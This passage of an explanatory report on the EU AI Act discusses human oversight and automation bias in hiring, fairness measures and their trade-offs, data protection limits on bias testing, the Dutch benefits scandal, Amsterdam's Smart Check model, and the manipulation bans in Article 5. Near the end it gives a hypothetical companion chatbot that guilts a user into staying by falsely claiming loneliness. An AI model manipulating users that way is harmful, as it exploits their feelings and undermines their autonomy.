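In another experiment, people had to notice the bias for themselves, and they followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs with advice from simulated AI models. For each job, participants saw two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The researchers added a fifth, unqualified candidate to obscure the purpose of the study (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

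Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues report that even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant could be swayed. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," said Kyra Wilson, the lead author.

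The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the European one, the people choosing knew what their AI did, and differences between the applicants gave them other reasons for their choices. In the American one, four of the five candidates were qualified, so following the AI seemed harmless. The American experiment is probably closer to the retailer's situation, where many of the 300 applicants could do the job and nobody has announced a bias.

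Doctors make similar mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show that they did worse with AI than without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

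Practice may not help much. The Parliament Magazine's article describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Better AI may even make oversight worse, because overseers who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a higher-quality AI.

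An override is not evidence of good judgement, so overseers should not simply override more often. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired worse employees on average. Managers may have overridden the test more often when good applicants were scarce, which would explain part of the difference.

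### Oversight that worked

Human overseers do sometimes correct a machine's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's examples include child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Kaya and Bogers offer more detailed evidence from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has suggested 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can look through these suggestions or skip them before searching for themselves.

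The researchers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, they divided the share of available women who made the list by the share of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means parity. A ratio of 0.7 means that if 10% of the men made the list, only 7% of the women did.

| Candidates on the list | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, without human review | 0.699 |
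| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the suggestions | 0.813 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after viewing the suggestions | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who viewed the suggestions | 0.854 |

Recruiters who reviewed the AI's suggestions chose a more balanced group than the AI would have. The group was more balanced still when they then also searched for candidates themselves, and more balanced than when recruiters worked without the AI. The balance improved at each step, from viewing a candidate to clicking on the CV to making contact. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices.

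The comparison is not a randomised experiment, because recruiters chose which jobs to review suggestions for. Some kinds of jobs may have had more suitable women. The ratios cover all available CVs, not only those of people qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. So the study gives good evidence that reviewing the suggestions made the lists more balanced, but weaker evidence that AI made the recruiters themselves fairer.

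Two features of the process probably helped. First, Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters could not easily favour men. The AI may have learned its bias from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. Second, the recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and could replace the AI's suggestions with candidates they found themselves, whereas the retailer's recruiter looks only at the top 20. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly calls a nominal human in the loop weak evidence of protection unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

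### The freedom to override a fair system

An overseer who can correct a discriminatory system can also introduce discrimination into a fair one. Suppose the retailer fixes its tool and the new shortlist has ten women and ten men. The recruiter, who has a slight preference for men, interviews seven men and three women. Article 14 requires the provider to make that choice possible. If the retailer forbade such choices, she could no longer interview a good applicant whom the tool had misjudged.

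Gaudeul and colleagues would limit overrides to matters that people can judge better than the AI, and would review those overrides for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends setting clear guidelines for overrides, continuously monitoring outcomes, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The retailer could ask its recruiter to record a reason whenever she departs from the ranking. This might discourage prejudiced overrides, but the extra work would also discourage useful ones, so the retailer would need to check which it had reduced.

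A recruiter who considers one applicant at a time also can't easily detect discrimination, because it often shows up only across hundreds of decisions. Someone else has to compare the totals for men and women. Jobindex's approach suggests a sensible way to divide the work, in which the people choosing candidates can't see the candidates' gender and separate analysts estimate it afterwards to check for bias. But the analysts need data about a sensitive trait, or a reliable way to infer it, so checking for fairness conflicts with protecting privacy.

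Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no provisions on oversight by the whole organisation or on how long oversight should last. The retailer could therefore train one recruiter well and never look at the totals. The experiments suggest this would be a mistake. An analyst who checked the shortlists every month would probably protect applicants better than a second recruiter with the same habits as the first.

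### What the draft standard covers

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to give Article 14 its technical detail. The German standards body DIN published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency, according to *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA wrote as interim advice for companies. The draft applies to every sector and mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It would therefore influence the design of a hiring tool more than the daily work of the person using it.

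The draft ties oversight to the provider's risk management. Under it, the provider identifies scenarios in which something could go wrong and considers how quickly a person must act to prevent harm (the reaction timeframe). For the self-driving car, this would have exposed the flaw in relying on a late alert. The draft also addresses conflicts and overloaded overseers.

It sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, people check what the system has already done, as when the retailer examines a month's shortlists. In alert-triggered intervention, the system alerts a person under set conditions, for example when almost everyone in the top 20 is a man. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it runs. Alerts save labour but work only as well as the rule that triggers them, and continuous monitoring requires the sustained attention that the car's operator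 failed to give.

The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. The retailer's recruiter disregards the ranking if she reads the applications herself without using it. She overrides it by moving the 45th applicant onto the shortlist, and she reverses the tool's rejection of an applicant by reopening the application. A tool could easily offer the first two functions without the third. The draft also has a section on bringing a system to a safe state, which corresponds to the stop button in Article 14.

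On automation bias, the draft covers testing as well as awareness. A provider could insert some deliberately bad rankings and count how many the recruiters catch. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests a more thorough experiment that compares people working alone with people who receive a bare prediction, a prediction with evidence, or help from a system that passes doubtful cases to them. The Parliament Magazine's article, written before the Act was final, called for mandatory randomised trials of high-risk systems, and for keeping any system off the market in its current form if oversight could not correct its biases. Such trials would be expensive for a small provider, but the conflicting results on hiring show why nobody should assume that a particular overseer will help.

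For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical barriers to using unreviewed matches, reviewers' competence and their independence from each other. The two-person check depends on this independence, because a second reviewer who can see that the first has confirmed a match may simply agree without assessing it herself.

### Systems that act before anyone can review them

Most of these arrangements assume that an AI produces a recommendation and then waits for a person to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight are based on systems that sort or score things and give the result to a person. An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself. If the retailer replaced its ranking tool with an agent, the agent might read all 300 applications, schedule 20 interviews and email 280 rejections within minutes.

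The draft standard has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One way to handle them is to build in operational constraints that the system cannot override, as Recital 73 of the AI Act recommends where appropriate. The retailer could let its agent draft rejections but not send them, or hold every message for a day so that a recruiter can check a sample. Either choice would slow the agent down somewhat, but applicants are unlikely to mind waiting another day for a rejection.

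Records can give a false impression of control. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion site that the Commission hosts, one participant argues that Article 14 assumes a period in which a person can still intervene. Most current tools can show that someone recorded an override, but few can show that the action was still reversible then. If a recruiter clicks "reject this decision" after the email has gone out, the override is logged but nothing changes for the applicant.

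Reviewing decisions afterwards can still help if the company can undo the damage. The retailer could write to rejected applicants and reopen their applications if it had not yet filled the job. No one can reverse an action such as revealing an applicant's health data to a stranger, so the only effective human decision in such cases comes earlier, when someone in command decides what the agent may do.

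## Whether discrimination can be removed without giving up other values

Half of the retailer's 300 applicants were women, but only 8 of the 20 people on its shortlist are. Even if an analyst found the same gap in every month's shortlist, they would still need a standard for judging it. They would have to find out whether the gap was unlawful, and whether the retailer could close it without choosing worse managers or prying into applicants' private lives.

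### What counts as discrimination in EU law

The legal definitions of discrimination come from several EU directives, which member states must write into their own laws. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of that origin, which a court assesses by comparing them with someone in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives extend this protection to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

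EU directives protect some traits from discrimination only in some settings. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that employers may not discriminate on any of the six protected grounds, but that the directives on goods and services cover only ethnic origin and sex. None of the directives covers income or social background. A bank that gives low scores to people from poor postcodes therefore breaches the goods and services directives only if this disadvantages an ethnic group or one sex.

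An employer can justify indirect discrimination much more easily than direct discrimination, so which kind a court finds can affect the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits as indirect discrimination, because the rule applied to everyone but excluded far more women than men. It treated the rejection of a pregnant woman as direct discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. Neither kind requires an intention to discriminate.

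AI systems often fall between these examples. Amazon was developing a CV-sorting tool, which it says it never used, that penalised signs of an applicant's gender, such as membership of a women's chess team. Weerts and colleagues think a court could have classified it either way, since the Court has been inconsistent about which proxies are inseparable from a protected trait. The Court decided, for instance, that country of birth was separable from ethnic origin. The retailer's tool ranks people with career breaks lower, which resembles the height rule. The retailer would have to show that an unbroken career makes someone a better manager and that no criterion that discriminates less would work as well.

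A claimant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Statistics can help but aren't essential. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, seemingly because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. A rejected job applicant would find it harder to shift the burden because, unlike the student, who could see the software fail, the applicant doesn't know how the tool ranked anyone.

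### Three measures of a fair selection

Suppose an employer could find out afterwards which applicants had been qualified. It could then compare how its tool treated two groups in at least three ways:

- Equal selection rates: the tool selects the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the tool misses the same share of qualified people in each group (the false negative rate) and selects the same share of unqualified people (the false positive rate).
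- Equal precision: the same share of the people selected from each group is qualified.

All three have some merit. A qualified woman wants the same chance of selection as a qualified man, which requires equal error rates. The recruiter has good reason to want equal precision, because if the women on the shortlist were less often qualified than the men, she would have an incentive to discount the tool's recommendations of women. Equal selection rates appeal to anyone who doubts that the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair.

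The measures of fairness conflict. For example, a tool assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80% of the people it selects are qualified, and it misses 20% of the qualified people. But it wrongly selects 20% of the unqualified people in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% in the second (4 of 80).

| | First group | Second group |
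|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 4 |
| Everyone selected | 50 | 20 |
| Precision | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The tool selects 40 qualified people from the first group. For its precision to be 80%, it must also select 10 of the group's 50 unqualified people. In the second group, it selects 16 qualified people, so it can select only 4 of the 80 unqualified people. An unqualified person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be selected. The selection rates also differ, at 50% and 20%.

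The employer can fix one measure only by making another worse. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 20%, it would have to select 16 unqualified people instead of 4, and precision in that group would fall to 50%. To equalise selection rates at 50%, it would have to select 50 people from a group with only 20 qualified members, so precision could not exceed 40%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *v* the precision and *m* the false negative rate, then the false positive rate *f* is:

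*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the tool selects (1 − *m*)*pN* qualified people. At precision *v*, it also selects an average of (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified people for each qualified one. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by the total number of unqualified people in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives *f*. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless precision is perfect, meaning the tool selects no unqualified people.

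Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They required that a given score mean the same thing in both groups, and that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in both. A tool can meet these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal shares of positive cases. Even to meet them all approximately, it must come close to one of those two situations. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with a recruiter would not avoid the conflict.

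The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis supports both findings. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

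Better data may improve a biased tool on every measure at once, because a poor tool can be worse than necessary on all of them. The proofs also take the share of qualified people as given, but the retailer knows only whom it hired in the past, which is a questionable record of who was qualified. Weerts and colleagues distinguish biased measurement, in which past managers overlooked qualified women, from a biased reality, in which women had fewer chances to gain the relevant experience. If measurement is the problem, correcting the records may bring the two groups' shares of qualified people closer together and ease the conflict between kinds of fairness. If women have had fewer chances, the retailer has to decide which kind matters most.

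### What equality law leaves open

EU law does not make that decision for the retailer. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a 2020 analysis of the Court's case law, found a clear gap between statistical measures and the Court's approach, which depends on context and often on intuition. The Court has not set a threshold either. In one case, 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal, and the Court thought this did not appear to be a considerable difference. The retailer shortlisted 8% of the men and about 5% of the women who applied. That gap is much larger relative to the men's rate, but it comes from only 20 people.

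Legally, the retailer can't defend a harmful criterion merely by saying it applies to everyone, and must use a less discriminatory method if one would achieve the same aim. But He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) stress in *Co-designing for Compliance* that no fairness measure can establish legality by itself. A court might find a tool discriminatory even though it scores well, or accept a disadvantage that has a good justification.

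Accuracy is one possible justification, and reducing bias can make a model less accurate, as it did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Weerts and colleagues think a court might accept this defence too readily. If past managers undervalued women, a model that accurately predicts their decisions will undervalue women too. The retailer should therefore have to show that its tool finds good managers, which is harder than showing that it reproduces past decisions.

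Weerts and colleagues also find signs that the law is meant to address entrenched inequality more than numerical gaps. One case concerned a cut to large pensions that mainly affected older men. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, argued that the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. By that reasoning, the retailer would need a stronger justification for a ranking that keeps women out of management than for one that disadvantages men to the same degree. The Court does not always reason this way, so the retailer can't use the principle to predict a judgment.

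The law also limits how the retailer may correct a gap. Lowering the cut-off score for applicants from an ethnic minority would equalise selection rates, but it would treat other applicants less favourably because of their ethnic origin, which looks like direct discrimination. The directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for existing disadvantages, so whether the lower cut-off is lawful depends partly on national law. Changing a criterion for everyone, for example by ignoring career breaks, is usually legally safer.

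### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10 of the AI Act requires checking data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The retailer can easily check for bias against women, since data protection law does not class sex as a special category of data. The special categories do include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and the law generally prohibits using such data.

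Leaving sensitive traits out of a model does not remove discrimination, because other information can act as a proxy for them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites several studies that found this approach ineffective. A provider also cannot easily tell whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group without data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts it from collecting.

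The Commission's 2021 proposal included an exception, which became Article 10(5) of the Act. Providers of high-risk systems could use special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted early on that providers of other systems could not rely on it. In July 2026 the amendment to the Act replaced Article 10(5), which did not yet apply, with Article 4a. As the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, an organisation must meet six conditions on top of ordinary data protection law:

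1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
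5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

To test for ethnic bias, the retailer would first have to consider whether artificial applicant records could reveal it. If not, it could ask applicants about their ethnic origin on a separate form that recruiters never see. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that companies check whether their logs record all access and allow someone to verify each deletion. Later using the answers for advertising would breach both the AI Act and data protection law, according to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024).

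The fourth and fifth conditions protect applicants but also make testing harder. If a retailer bought its tool, it would have the applicants' data while the supplier had the model, and it could not simply send the supplier the data. The duty to delete suits a bias that can be fixed permanently. If the bias returns after an update, the retailer may already have deleted the data needed to detect it.

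Article 4a also extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For them too, the data must be strictly necessary, all six conditions apply, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of public services. The legislators also wanted providers to be able to start testing before the high-risk duties apply.

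Data protection authorities supported the extension in principle. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the Commission's draft in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that an undetected bias could endanger more people than using sensitive data to find it. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard, which the draft had weakened to "necessary". For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to sufficiently serious harms and asked for examples.

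The legislators restored the requirement of strict necessity, specified the kinds of harm and added the example of permits, but did not expressly require the harm to be serious. The EDPB and EDPS had also complained that the draft left unclear whether companies had a duty to look for bias or were only allowed to. The final text states that the extension creates no such duty.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that providers with discretion over such rules may apply them inconsistently, or even deliberately in their own favour, at the expense of data protection. This risk is real, but the sixth condition gives data protection authorities records to inspect. *It's complicated* (2025) treats the exception more favourably, as a right the Act gives providers alongside its burdens. But outside the high-risk rules, a company with only a right to test may well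 decide not to, because testing costs money and could produce evidence for a lawsuit.

Before the amendment, he and colleagues found another gap. Article 10(5) covered the data for training, validating and testing a system. The Act also requires providers to monitor the system after sale, but did not clearly permit them to use sensitive data for this. Article 4a appears to close the gap for deployers, who are already using the system. For providers of high-risk systems, it still refers back to Article 10, so their position remains uncertain.

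### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt and poverty. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also describes evictions, mental illness and divorces.

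The tax administration had used a model to decide which claims its staff should examine more closely, and one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International reports that the model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. Article 15(4) of the AI Act now addresses such feedback loops, in which a system learns from the results of its own biased output. Weerts and colleagues emphasise that the scandal involved the administration's whole way of working, not just the model, so the 35,000 accusations are not a count of the model's errors.

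The directive on ethnic origin does not cover different treatment based on nationality. The Dutch data protection authority instead found that the model discriminated under the Charter, and that this use of the data therefore violated the principle of fairness in data protection law. It noted that nationality alone did not determine who could receive the benefit, since foreigners with a valid residence permit also qualified. The model could have used a single factor covering both Dutch nationals and foreigners with a valid permit.

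In this case, data protection law helped to enforce equality instead of obstructing it, but it did so late. Parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. The Court of Justice has accepted that a lack of transparency can help to shift the burden of proof, but this helps only people who already suspect discrimination.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

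In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers made these decisions at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can ask for bank records and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation can be very distressing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones and no bias against vulnerable groups.

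Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* used results from the city to analyse the model and compared several definitions of fairness.

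| Measure, original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the second measure, which is the reverse of precision, and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. Those judgements may themselves have been biased. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

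Before using the model on real cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts review those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

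The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities, and more to people with Western ones, among past cases that had deserved investigation. They did the reverse for cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between migrant background and suspicion. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost vanished, but the gap in precision grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents. At this stage the city told the public, in the Dutch Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

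In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

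Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low, because more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold explains the extra investigations but not the reversal. The pilot had only 1,600 applications to divide by sex and nationality, so some of the reversal may have been chance. The pilot is still good evidence that passing a bias test on old cases doesn't guarantee fairness on new ones.

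In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the experiment itself, writing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could conceal discrimination against migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who were also biased. Berkers has a point, but the city can train or replace caseworkers without buying a model. It had also promised a report on their biases, which it has repeatedly postponed.

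Data protection law also limited outside scrutiny. The city could not give Lighthouse Reports individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Other audits could follow this model, but the journalists had to trust the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What the draft standard on bias covers

Amsterdam had to choose its own measure of fairness, and a company might hope that a harmonised standard would make that choice for it. The draft standard prEN 18283 defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, it covers bias in any data that developers use to build or assess a system, and bias from the design of the algorithm. That scope is sensible, since Amsterdam could not have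 learned from balanced data alone that its model behaved differently in use.

The bias covered by the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Which bias is covered therefore depends heavily on the companies' own aims. The retailer could specify that it wanted equal accuracy for men and women, pass its own test and still shortlist few women. A standard could reasonably require the retailer to report several measures and explain its choice. But it could hardly prescribe one measure for hiring, welfare and medicine, and a court could still find that a company following the standard had discriminated.

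### Monitoring a hiring tool without seeing sensitive data

FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, looked for a way to monitor tools in use without revealing applicants' sensitive data to employers. Under data protection law, an employer might ask for explicit consent, but applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse, so their consent is unlikely to count as freely given.

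He and colleagues developed FINDHR's solution with the job platform InfoJobs. An independent third party asks applicants for their sensitive data only after they have learned the outcome of their application. Participation is voluntary, and the employer plays no part in collecting the data. The third party and the platform then use multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

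In a simplified example, two organisations can count the minority applicants on a shortlist without learning who they are. Each applicant's answer is coded as 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else, then split into two random-looking numbers that add up to the answer. Each organisation receives one of the numbers, so neither can read the answer. Each then adds up its numbers for everyone on the shortlist, and the two totals together give the number of minority applicants.

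An alternative, differential privacy, protects individuals by adding random noise to the published figures. He and colleagues preferred exact calculation because hiring often involves small numbers, which noise can easily distort. They built a monitoring dashboard and tried it on a large employment platform. The approach requires a third party that applicants trust and someone willing to pay for it.

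The company's staff raised problems that encryption can't solve. They wanted to know how many applicants a comparison needs and how large a gap should trigger an alert, but a single baseline is hard to set for very different jobs. They also needed a definition of a qualified candidate, because nobody can calculate error rates or precision without one.

Combined disadvantages are even harder to detect. Keita (2025), in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*, reports on a panel at which FINDHR's legal researcher, Nina Baranowska, described how traits such as gender and ethnicity can together produce a distinct form of disadvantage. The Court of Justice has so far not explicitly recognised this. In one case it held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination if neither did separately.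 Each additional trait also divides the applicants into smaller groups. If six of the retailer's 150 female applicants belong to a particular minority and none of the six is shortlisted, chance could easily explain the result.

More data would help, but applicants who distrust employers may not provide it. The data used to detect discrimination could then leave out the people most likely to have faced it before.

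## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A bank's app could push an expensive loan to every customer who runs short of money, regardless of sex or origin. The bank would pass a test for discrimination but might still be manipulating its customers. Whether it is depends on how manipulation differs from persuasion, which philosophers have argued about for decades.

There is less disagreement about why the difference between persuasion and manipulation matters than about where it lies. Manipulation violates a person's autonomy. A lender who frightens a customer into signing a loan, instead of explaining the terms and leaving her to decide, uses her to reach a sales target and wrongs her even if the loan turns out well.

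### Bypassed reason, hidden influence and exploited weakness

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By this definition, the loan offer is probably acceptable if the app shows the interest rate clearly and gives the customer time to think. A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, is harder to judge. Suppose a user types "goodnight" and the app replies that it will be lonely without her. The reply is a problem because the app's claim is probably false, not because it appeals to her feelings. Feelings can respond to good reasons, and a real friend's loneliness would be one.

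The researcher Théo Antunes sets a stricter standard, reserving the word "persuasion" for attempts to convince through logical reasoning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. Few advertisements would meet this standard. A holiday advertisement that shows only a photograph of a beach, for example, contains no argument.

In *Online Manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The loan offer looks worse on this view, because the customer doesn't know that the app timed it by reading her balance. Telling her would remove the secrecy, but she may still take the loan if she can't pay her rent. The chatbot's reply isn't hidden. A user can realise that the company wants to keep her talking and still feel too guilty to leave, so this account misses part of what is wrong.

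In *Manipulation*, the philosopher Joel Rudinow (1978) counted both deception and playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation. His account covers both cases, since the bank plays on financial distress and the companion app on guilt. But if the bank offered the same customer a cheap overdraft at the same moment, it would also be responding to her distress, and few people would object. Applying his account therefore also requires judging whose interests the influence serves.

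### The conditions in Article 5

The AI Act uses elements of all three accounts. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain weaknesses. Parliament widened both bans during the negotiations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. In the Commission's original proposal, the first ban covered only subliminal techniques and the second did not mention people's social or economic situation.

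| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Material distortion of behaviour | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | The exploitation materially distorts their behaviour |
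| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

A practice is illegal only if it meets every condition in one of the columns. There must also be a plausible causal link from the method to the changed behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm.

The Act does not define the three techniques, so the European Commission defined them in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique aims to control behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or a person's circumstances. It may be illegal even if people notice it, as long as they can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false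 or misleading information.

Material distortion means a substantial effect on someone's choices. Consumer law contains a similar idea. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when an AI system tailors its message to one person.

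The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether small harms add up. The requirement of significant harm fits poorly with the purpose of the bans, which the Commission describes as protecting autonomy and stopping AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A company can use someone as a tool without harming her significantly, and the Act does not prohibit this.

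### Examples inside and outside the bans

The guidelines contain many examples, some of which the Future of Privacy Forum repeats.

| Example | Banned? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
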